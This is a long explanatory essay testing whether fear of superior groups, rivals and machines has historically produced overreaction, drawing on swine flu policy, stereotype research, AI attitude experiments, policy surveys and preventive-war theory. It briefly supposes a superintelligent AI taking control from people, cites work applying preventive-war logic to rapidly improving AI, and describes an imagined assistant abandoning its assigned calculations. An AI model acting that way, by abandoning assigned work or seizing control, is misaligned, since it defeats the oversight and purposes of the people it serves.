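# Fear of Superior Intelligence and Human Policy Toward AI: The Historical Comparisons

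## What the claim says and how to test it

People have often feared groups, states and inventions that seemed more capable than themselves. They have responded by expelling trading minorities, fighting rising powers, banning machines and pausing research. The subject has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because leading AI companies are working toward superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers think calls to halt or slow that work repeat an old mistake. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, places these calls in a long history of "othering", the habit of treating a group as suspect because it differs, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). Other writers reply that this time the fear is well founded.

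The fear of superior machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants and that people were building their own successors: "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." He thought machines would need people to feed and repair them, and would probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, but he still called for "war to the death" against every machine. The letter is at least half satire, and Butler later worked its ideas into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

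### The three links

The claim that fear of AI repeats a historical pattern has three parts: people perceive another party as more capable than themselves, this perception makes them afraid, and their fear leads to policy that does more harm than good. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, so a historical case supports the whole claim only if all three happened in it.

A panic counts as evidence for the claim only if perceived superiority helped to cause it. Many scares have nothing to do with anyone's superiority, such as American officials' alarm over a strain of swine flu in 1976. The best way to test for this cause is to compare the feared group with similar groups that nobody thought superior. If rulers treated them all equally badly, perceived superiority explains little of that treatment.

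People can also stay calm about abilities they see as superior to their own. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and governments have not restricted them. Patients look for surgeons who know more than they do.

Fear may produce no policy. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner list several alarms on which regulators never acted. One concerned a supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. The alarm lowered vaccination rates in the United Kingdom for a time, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The opposite error is to attribute a policy to fear when it had another motive. A king who owes money to a community of lenders has a reason to expel them whether or not he fears them.

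Finally, fear may produce a sensible policy. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form carcinogens called nitrosamines. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban would have increased the risk of botulism. Hansen and Tickner recount that in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead lowered the amount of nitrite and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

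The nitrite rule falls between restriction and accommodation. *Restriction* means banning, excluding, expelling, pausing or tightly limiting the feared group or technology. *Accommodation* means giving it a recognised and lawful place, through rights, trade, treaties or regulated use. The rule is closer to accommodation because producers had to use less nitrite but could keep using it. *Reactive policy* means policy that a government adopts mainly in response to alarm or a recent event, with little weighing of costs and alternatives. The term describes how officials reached a decision, so a reactive policy can still turn out to be right.

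### Why an empty scare need not be an overreaction

A *false positive* is action against a danger that did not exist or was minor, and a *false negative* is failure to act against a real danger. Hansen and Tickner use a stricter test for regulatory false positives, which requires that authorities took actual measures and that later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent) that the suspected risk was absent.

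Officials decide before that later evidence exists. Under the *precautionary principle*, a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to put off protective action. The European Environment Agency describes the principle as a legal and moral justification for acting sooner on early warnings. But it does not specify how probable the harm must be, or how much a measure can cost, for action to be sensible. Without those thresholds, nobody can tell a reasonable precaution from an *overreaction*, which is a measure whose expected cost exceeded the harm it could be expected to prevent, given what was knowable at the time.

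A simple rule supplies the missing part. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it comes, *e* the share of that loss that the restriction would avert, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The restriction is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that *C* is 1, *L* is 100 and *e* is 0.5. The restriction would then avert a loss of 50 if the danger were real, so it is worth imposing when *p* is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, the expected benefit is 2.5, against a cost of 1. Yet the danger would never appear in 19 out of 20 such situations, so even a government that followed the rule perfectly would accumulate many false positives, which critics could cite as costly and unnecessary.

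The same arithmetic applies when people dismiss a danger because it is unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a common reaction to scenarios of AI catastrophe, which people consider too improbable or too distant to deserve concern. A low probability alone doesn't settle whether a precaution is worth taking, because that also depends on its cost and the size of the loss. The probability still matters a great deal, and in the example 1 percent would be too low to justify acting.

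### When either side of the sum is permanent

The 2 percent threshold changes a lot once the example includes time. A government can lift a pause on research, but it cannot easily bring back a community that it has expelled. Losses also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Situation | *C* | *e* | *L* | Restriction pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
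| Starting example | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% |
| Restriction that a review can end early | 0.2, then 0.8 more if the danger is real | 0.5 | 100 | about 0.4% |
| Restriction with lasting costs | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 20% |
| Loss from which society largely recovers | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| Permanent loss | 1 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Restriction that averts almost nothing | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | never |

The second row assumes that a review one fifth of the way through reveals whether the danger is real. The government loses 0.2 in any case and the remaining 0.8 only if the review confirms the danger, so the break-even point solves 50*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*. This assumption favors restriction, because reviews can be inconclusive and governments do not always lift a measure when the reason for it has gone. The last row matters as much as any other, because a ban that rivals ignore may avert so little harm that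 it is not justified even if the danger is real, and a threat against a rival state can make *e* negative by causing the war it was meant to prevent.

For every case in the table, a large enough *L* makes almost any probability seem to justify almost any restriction, so the calculation has to count permanent losses on both sides, including those the restriction itself might cause. It also has to count harm to everyone. If a majority includes its own fears in *L* but leaves the suffering of an expelled minority out of *C*, persecution will seem justified. Many people would add that no result of the calculation could justify expelling innocent people, and for human groups the rule is better used to expose bad arguments for restriction than to support good ones.

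### The rule applied: swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died. The cause was a new flu strain that resembled the virus of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people worldwide. President Gerald Ford decided to immunise the whole American population and committed $135 million to vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million people received it, but the epidemic never came. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) lists the programme as one of four authentic false positives among 88 alleged ones.

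Whether it was also an overreaction depends on what the officials could know in March 1976. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg interviewed them for *The Swine Flu Affair* and found that most members of the expert advisory committee had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have averted half of such a loss, the programme would have been worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 4 percent on the 1957 figure, or about 7 percent on the 1968 figure. Both thresholds fall within the experts' range, so a member who believed 20 percent should have voted for the programme, and one who believed 2 percent should have voted against it unless they also feared something close to 1918, which would have pushed the threshold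 far lower.

The committee never had that argument; its members kept their estimates to themselves. In the chapter *Cooper Endorses*, Neustadt and Fineberg translate the estimates into odds of 49 to 1 or 4 to 1 against a pandemic, and show how these became a "strong possibility" in the memorandum to the President. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability and was told it was unknown. He concluded that the government had to act, since no politician could tell voters afterwards that the risk had seemed too small to bother with.

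One committee member, Reuel Stallones, later explained the reasoning with a table of four boxes, which Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce in their closing reflections. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one box, a pandemic without a programme. This amounted to setting *C* at zero in the rule. But the programme cost money and, according to Hansen and Tickner, led to some unintended deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. The decision was defensible on the figures available, but the way officials reached it fits the definition of reactive policy rather well.

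They could have taken a more reversible course by stockpiling the vaccine. Russell Alexander, another member, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile it instead of injecting it, and nobody answered him. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, and his staff had already rejected the idea. Immunity took two weeks to develop after an injection and flu could spread across a city in that time, so waiting would have lowered *e*. This was a serious objection, but Neustadt and Fineberg argue that manufacture and mass inoculation should have been separate decisions, with a public trigger for inoculation, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Waiting would have saved little money, because vaccine made up $100 million of the $134 million in Sencer's estimate. But because the disease did not arrive, waiting would have spared 40 million people an injection.

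AI policy has the same problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that early measures might prove "unnecessary", and points to safeguards that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, which turns Alexander's question into a procedure. Such triggers work only if the warning comes before the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), on artificial general intelligence, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms are severe, but expects that AI will usually advance without large sudden jumps, so that developers can foresee risks in time. The 2025 safety report allows for sudden leaps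 that could make mitigation impossible. Much of the disagreement about acting now or later is about whether AI will advance gradually enough to give warning.

### Three traps in arguing from history

Even with the rule, past cases can mislead, because the remembered ones are a selected sample. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's series on early warnings contained only false negatives. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Critics of regulation, meanwhile, have compiled books of supposed false alarms. Reading only one of these collections would give a wrong idea of how often alarm is justified. Chroniclers likewise recorded expulsions and massacres more readily than long periods in which a prosperous minority lived undisturbed. The atomic bomb, a favourite comparison for AI, is a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy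 in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites this and biases in the surviving record as limits on the lessons available. No record could contain a catastrophe that left nobody to write it, so the absence of one from history is weak evidence about *p*.

A restriction that prevents harm can also look unnecessary. If a government restricts something and no disaster follows, the danger may have been imaginary, the restriction may have worked, or people may have been lucky. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that officials who prepare for a pandemic that does not come seem to have overreacted, but that critics would have faulted them for doing too little if one had come in 1976. To check whether a measure worked, researchers can look at places or people it did not reach. Some 160 million Americans went without the vaccine in 1976 and still no epidemic broke out, so vaccination cannot explain why there was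 none. Few historical cases offer such a clear comparison. Without one, the absence of disaster does not prove that a restriction worked or that it was foolish.

The term "more capable" can also mislead, because its meaning changes between comparisons. Applied to a minority, it usually refers to success in trade, lending or the professions, and such a group may be unable to defend itself. Applied to a state, it refers to wealth and armed force, which can be used for conquest. Applied to a machine, it refers to performance on tasks, which is uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but still made mistakes counting the objects in a picture. Such examples go out of date quickly. A high score also does not by itself give a system control over anything. Control depends on what people connect the system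 to and what it can do once connected. A superintelligent system might combine the minority's skill with the state's power, or it might have neither the minority's vulnerability nor the state's reasons to bargain.

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces how European thinkers from Aristotle onward used supposed differences in intelligence to justify slavery, colonial rule and the subjection of women. People raised to believe that the more intelligent are natural masters, he argues, will readily expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, whose position long rested on that belief, have been the loudest in warning of the danger. If Cave is right, part of the fear of AI comes from a false belief about who deserves to rule. That would not settle whether a system much more capable than people could take control from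 them.

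## How perceived superiority becomes fear and hostility

Superior ability alone cannot explain why people resent a capable rival, since patients readily trust surgeons who know more than they do. The stereotype content model, a widely used theory in social psychology, adds a judgment about intentions. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) proposed that people who meet an unfamiliar person or group want to know what that person or group intends toward them and whether they can carry it out. People judge intentions as *warmth* (friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness) and ability as *competence* (skill, intelligence and confidence).

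### Why people envy the competent but cold

The model traces both judgments to a group's place in society. People judge a group competent when its members hold prestigious jobs and earn well. They judge it cold if they believe that money or power going to the group leaves less for them. A successful group that is also seen as a competitor therefore looks both able and willing to do harm, and the typical response is envy.

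Other combinations produce other emotions. The table shows all four, together with the treatment that a later extension of the model predicts for each.

| How people judge the group | Its perceived position | Typical emotion | Predicted treatment | Examples from the US surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and warm | High status, not competing | Admiration | Help and cooperation | Students, the middle class |
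| Competent but cold | High status, competing | Envy | Convenient cooperation, but also attack | Rich people, Asians, Jews |
| Warm but incompetent | Low status, not competing | Pity | Help, but also neglect | Elderly and disabled people |
| Incompetent and cold | Low status, competing | Contempt | Attack and neglect | Welfare recipients, homeless people |

Fiske and colleagues surveyed nine American samples. In the first two, 73 students and 38 other adults from Massachusetts rated 23 groups on five-point scales. In both samples, Asians, Jews, Black professionals, businesswomen, feminists, northerners and rich people fell into a single cluster, which the students rated higher on competence (4.04) than on warmth (3.12). Later samples, which included Colorado students and retirees in Florida and Illinois, gave similar results. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*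 (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) reports that researchers have since repeated the work in 17 other countries. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* mentions some differences in post-Soviet samples.

Across groups, ratings of status and competence had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. To check whether they had measured the same thing twice, Fiske and colleagues dropped a question about education, which overlapped with intelligence, and the correlation stayed at 0.98. People seem to infer ability largely from success, so a prosperous minority can gain a reputation for superior ability that nobody has tested. A chess program's reputation has a firmer basis because anyone can watch it win.

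The evidence that competition leads to judgments of coldness is weaker. When Fiske and colleagues averaged the answers in each sample, groups seen as competitors scored lower on warmth, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.69. Within each person's answers, the average correlation was only −0.11 to −0.36, and about a quarter of the people in the first two samples did not show the predicted pattern. Fatigue may explain some of this, since each of them gave 598 ratings, and the correlations were stronger with shorter questionnaires.

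The evidence on envy is even more limited. Only 55 students, 50 of them women, answered the questions about emotions. They rated the competent but cold groups 2.58 out of 5 for envy, well above any other cluster, but 2.82 for admiration. The surveys also asked how American society views each group, in the hope that people would be more candid than if asked about their own prejudices. The results therefore show what people believe others think, which may differ from what they would feel or do themselves.

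The model also explains little about fear. The students rated 24 emotions, including "fearful", but the answers on fear did not group consistently with admiration, contempt, envy or pity, and the researchers dropped the item. Intergroup emotions theory, a separate theory, deals with fear more directly. According to a 2008 chapter by Cuddy and colleagues, it holds that people who think their own side is stronger than a hostile group feel anger and want to attack, while people who think the other side is stronger feel fear. If that is right, a majority may attack an envied minority partly because the minority cannot fight back. Fear of a stronger party is closer to a state's reaction to a rising rival, and it could lead to submission or bargaining as easily as to an attack.

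Surveys of real groups cannot show which judgment causes which, so researchers also invented immigrant groups and varied their status and whether they would compete with the local population. Participants then predicted how people would feel when the immigrants arrived. The 2008 chapter reports that they expected the most envy toward high-status competitors, as the model predicts. The model also predicts the most contempt toward low-status competitors, but participants expected less contempt for them than for the high-status ones.

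A group can be driven out without being seen as superior. Cuddy and colleagues cite the Chinese migrants who helped build American railroads in the nineteenth century. Americans regarded them as neither especially competent nor especially trustworthy, and expelled them. The stereotype of the excessively competent Chinese American came only with twentieth-century migrants, many of them entrepreneurs and technical experts. The earlier expulsion was therefore not a case of fear of superior ability, though the later stereotype can make it look like one.

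### Convenient cooperation and sudden attack

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) extended the model from emotions to behaviour in *The BIAS Map* (BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"). They distinguish active treatment, which people direct at a group on purpose, from passive treatment, which takes less effort. Active harm ranges from insults and harassment to internment and genocide, while passive harm means neglecting or excluding a group. Passive help includes shopping at a store whose owners one dislikes or hiring people one would never invite home.

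In this account, warmth mainly determines active treatment, because a group's intentions seem urgent. People defend groups that appear friendly and attack those that appear hostile. Competence mainly determines passive treatment. People tend to cooperate with competent groups, which control things they want, and to ignore groups with nothing to offer. An envied group, seen as competent but hostile, therefore receives both cooperation and attack.

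Cuddy and colleagues think social conditions determine whether people cooperate with an envied group or become hostile to it. In normal times, people cooperate in the hope of gaining some of what the group has. When misfortunes spread and a society becomes unstable, people look for someone to blame, and a group reputed to be both capable and ill-intentioned seems a plausible culprit. Such blame can end in ethnic cleansing or genocide.

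The 2007 study included two surveys, with 616 participants in total, and two experiments with 350. One survey was a telephone poll of 571 American adults, weighted to match the national population, in which each person rated four of 20 groups. Envied groups did attract both convenient cooperation and active harm. Emotions predicted these tendencies more strongly than stereotypes did, so how people treat a capable group seems to depend more on what they feel about it than on how capable they think it is.

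These surveys asked people how a group tends to be treated. Respondents answered once, in peacetime, so the surveys could not test the hypothesis that cooperation turns to attack when order breaks down. The record of anti-Jewish pogroms offers a better test, because historians and economists can compare the dates of the violence with those of economic and political crises.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the BIAS map gives superiority a smaller role than the historical claim does. The map predicts active harm toward every group that people judge cold, including homeless people, who are not envied, and help toward highly competent groups that people judge warm. Superior ability mainly makes a group that people already distrust look powerful enough to have caused their troubles, and does not provoke attack on its own.

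A hostile stereotype can also result from a motive to act against a group. Fiske and colleagues point out that calling a successful group cold helps to justify action against it. People who want a competitor's shop or an unpaid debt to disappear have a reason to believe the worst about the competitor or creditor, and in those cases the stereotype explains little by itself.

### Realistic and symbolic threats

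Integrated threat theory, which the psychologist Walter Stephan and his colleagues developed to explain prejudice between human groups, distinguishes realistic threats from symbolic ones. A *realistic threat* is a perceived danger to safety, jobs, resources or power, while a *symbolic threat* is a perceived danger to identity, values or a sense of being special. Opponents of immigration, for instance, may worry about wages, the survival of a language and way of life, or both.

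"Realistic" describes the type of harm and does not mean the danger is real. A worker who wrongly believes that a machine will replace him perceives a realistic threat. A painter who keeps every client but feels that image generators have diminished her craft perceives a symbolic one. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to AI, counting threats to jobs, energy and human existence as realistic and threats to human uniqueness, values and autonomy as symbolic.

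The difference matters when a government weighs a restriction's drawbacks against the harm it would prevent. Evidence can correct an estimate of lost jobs or accidents, but feeling less special is much harder to quantify, although people may reasonably care about that too. The two concerns also call for different remedies. Safety testing can address a fear of accidents, but someone troubled that machines now write poetry would need something else, such as labels on machine-made poems.

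People who perceive one kind of threat tend to perceive the other. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.65 between the two in an experiment on robots. Someone who speaks only of safety may therefore also be worried about human identity, but the correlation does not show which concern came first or whether the safety argument is sound.

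### What happens when the superior party is a machine

The 2016 robot experiment comes closest to testing superiority directly. Yogeeswaran and colleagues recruited 311 American adults online and showed each a four-minute documentary-style video. Half saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, made to look like its engineer. The others saw the same interview with NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. In the video, participants were told either that the new robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, or that they could do these things better than people.

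The claim of superiority had an effect only when the robot looked human. Among people who saw the android, the claim raised perceived threat to jobs, safety and resources from 4.33 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale, and perceived threat to human identity from 3.87 to 4.56. It lowered their support for robotics research from 5.94 to 5.12 out of 10. Among people who saw NAO, the claim made no significant difference to any of these measures, and average support for research was slightly higher when the claim was made.

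Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior performance to matter by itself, but it did not. They suggest that viewers may have seen NAO as a useful tool that people control. This would fit the stereotype content model, in which ability alarms people only when they also doubt the intentions behind it, but the experiment did not measure what viewers believed about control. It also used just one robot of each kind, and the two may have differed in how friendly or repellent they seemed. The drop in support for research was barely statistically significant, and the robots' abilities were partly fictional. The study is best treated as evidence of how Americans in 2016 reacted to a robot they had never encountered.

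Pauketat and colleagues tested a different feature, autonomy, meaning the capacity to govern oneself. They cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI as autonomous judged it more competent but less warm, a combination that attracts envy when people see it in human groups. In four experiments with a total of 2,702 American participants, they described an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on at any time and had decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until someone turned it on. In other versions, which varied sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), Corion either took intense pleasure in a cool breeze or felt nothing.

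Participants then said how harmful they thought AI in general was and whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The table shows differences measured in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Participants | What the description varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose by 0.28 | No significant change |
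| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose by 0.32 | Rose by 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Both, separately and together | Rose with autonomy, unchanged by sentience | Unchanged by autonomy, fell with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without using the two words | Rose slightly with autonomy, unchanged by sentience | Unchanged by either |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but did not change support for bans in any of them. Sentience had no consistent effect. Pauketat and colleagues think that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have changed how people reacted to sentience, or that participants in the second experiment may have assumed a sentient machine would also be autonomous.

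Fear of AI may still lead people to want bans, even though the descriptions of Corion did not clearly raise support for them. Within each experiment, participants who saw more harm were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A third factor, such as a general distrust of technology, could produce both attitudes. But the descriptions may also have had little effect on support because they hardly frightened anyone. In the first experiment, perceived harm rose by 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.51 came from fear causing support for bans, that support would have risen by only about 0.14. The observed difference was 0.12, too small for a sample of 254 to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, the same reasoning predicts a rise of about 0.06, and the observed difference was close to zero. The experiments therefore show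 that a slight increase in fear has little or no effect on support for bans, but they cannot show what a large increase would do.

The policy questions also matched the description poorly. They included a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and a ban on developing sentient AI. A participant who disliked that Corion switched itself on could not ask for limits on that. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a measure much closer to what had worried people.

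Participants who read about the autonomous Corion were slightly more afraid of AI, but they were also more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In the first experiment, the effect on one measure of this inclination was 0.44 standard deviations, larger than the effect on perceived harm. Nobody told participants that Corion was better than people at anything, so they were reacting to its independence rather than to superiority.

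Wang (2026) examined zero-sum beliefs about AI in ten studies, presented in the poster *Defending Human Identity* at the annual convention of the Association for Psychological Science in Barcelona. A zero-sum belief is the idea that whatever AI gains people must lose, which is close to what Fiske and colleagues call competition. These beliefs made people more averse to AI by increasing the sense that it threatens human identity. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and when it did tasks that people also do. It was weaker when the task was dangerous, presumably because few people feel diminished when a machine does dangerous work.

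People in Wang's studies reacted defensively by denying that the AI was competent and refusing to identify with it, which is not what the historical claim would suggest. Someone who protects their self-image by insisting that a machine is stupid has less reason to call for banning it, and may even underestimate a real danger. The studies were reported in a poster, which carries less weight than published experiments with open data, and they concern willingness to adopt AI, a personal choice rather than a policy. Still, they suggest that symbolic threat can lead to dismissal as well as alarm.

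### What worried people want governments to do

Policy surveys reach more people than the experiments do and distinguish better between a ban and a rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The questions were about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel from their own point of view, so the answers do not apply to AI in general.

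| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
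| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |

The public saw more danger than the researchers did and wanted more restriction, as one would expect if fear makes people want restriction. But researchers also know more about the technology and have careers that depend on it, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Comparing the public's answers to different questions is more informative. The number of people who considered such systems more dangerous was almost twice the number who wanted governments to ban them, but slightly lower than the number who supported regulation. More people wanted developers to hold back voluntarily than wanted the law to force them to. Dreksler and colleagues note that an earlier survey found majority support for banning sentient AI, so the level of support seems to depend on the wording or the date.

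The most recent and by far the largest of these studies is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because respondents had to choose between whole proposals, their choices show what they would give up, which a simple question about whether they favour safety would not.

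Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was about four times as large as the preference for government control or for international rules. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

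People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This is the best evidence in these studies that fear and demand for protective policy are correlated across countries, but it does not show that one causes the other. Neither political ideology nor occupation made a difference. The result for occupation is surprising if fear for one's own job drives support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about jobs may be widely shared across occupations. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more, so ignorance is a poor explanation for that support.

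None of the proposals was a ban or a pause, so the study doesn't show how many worried respondents would have chosen one. Among the options offered, they favored keeping AI in use under safety rules. In the terms used for human groups and older technologies, this is closer to accommodation than to restriction. Fear of AI does appear to increase demand for government action, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Where surveys offer both regulation and prohibition, regulation gets far more support.

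That preference may change. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where prominent events have strongly affected public opinion, and they expect views on AI to change as people experience its effects. All these studies asked people to imagine a machine or a rule in relatively calm conditions. If Cuddy and colleagues' hypothesis about envied groups is right, answers given in calm conditions are a poor guide to what people will support in a crisis.

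## Why states attack or appease rising rivals

The psychological studies describe a fear mixed with envy and stereotypes, but states can fight a growing rival without either. Their leaders may judge the rival's strength and aims correctly and bear it no ill will, yet still take *preventive action*, which means attacking or restricting a rising party now because it will be stronger later. If such a decision can be rational, an attack on a rising rival does not by itself show that anyone was prejudiced or mistaken.

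### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys lives and wealth, and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. An explanation has to show what stopped them from finding a deal that both preferred, not only that each side hoped to gain from war.

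In Fearon's example, two parties divide $100. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum in a war, but the war would cost each of them $20. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, such as 60–40. More generally, suppose that A would win a prize worth 1 with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two sides *a* and *b*. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *b*. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range, which widens as the costs of war rise.

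The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize or compensate each other, and that their leaders do not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles. It holds however unequal the sides are. A much stronger side can demand better terms, but both still gain by avoiding war.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may fight anyway. One is private information. Each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. The other is a *commitment problem*, where a deal would benefit both sides but one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. States face this problem because no court or police force can make them keep their promises.

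### Why a declining state may attack

In a simple example of how this leads to war, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but its chance falls to 0.2 in the second. The winner of a first-period war takes the prize in both periods, and any war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Total |
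|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Peace without a binding agreement | at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | at least 0.9 | 2 |
| Binding agreement | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

Under peace, B can offer A at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B, now strong, need not leave it more. A therefore expects at most 1.1 from peace and 1.5 from war. The binding agreement, which would give A everything in the first period and 0.6 in the second, leaving B 0.4, would be better than war for both. But B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so it would not settle for 0.4 then, and A attacks because it can foresee this.

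The example assumes that B gets all the benefit of avoiding a second-period war. If A got it instead, A would receive 0.3 in that period and 1.3 in total, which is still less than 1.5.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It doesn't expect the rival to attack, and neither state has misjudged anything.

A attacks because the balance of strength is about to change greatly and war would do little enough damage to be worth the gamble. If A's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, peace could give it 1.5, the same as war. If war took 0.7 from each side, attacking would give A 0.9, less than the 1 it could have by taking the first prize and losing the second. If A's chance of winning were 0.2 in both periods, war would be worth only 0.3 to it, and B could easily offer as much, so A has a reason to bargain with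 a rival that is already far superior.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Bargaining can break down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of his model, a declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points, if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both sides care about the long run. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous because the two sides can adjust their terms at each step when power shifts gradually. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, extends this reasoning to AI systems whose abilities grow quickly.

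The theory identifies when war is tempting but does not predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance. Fearon accepts that many wars are partly caused by irrational leaders, or by leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear the losses.

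### German fear of Russia in 1914

German leaders before the First World War were in a position much like A's. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), a Harvard collection of great-power rivalries, describes what they saw. In 1913 Russia announced plans to enlarge its army, which was likely to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. French money was also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed Russian mobilisation would take six weeks, long enough for Germany to defeat France first and then turn east.

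This fear depended on the alliance between France and Russia. In a review of a book on power shifts in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), the political scientist Jack Levy points out that German leaders feared a war on two fronts, rather than a war with Russia alone, after Russian growth had ruined their plan. Many of them favoured fighting while they could still win.

In principle, Russia could have made a deal, promising not to use its growing strength against Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its earlier intentions.

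This fits the model well, but Fearon does not believe that preventive logic alone caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria impose its demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's future strength made them more willing to risk a general war if Russia refused.

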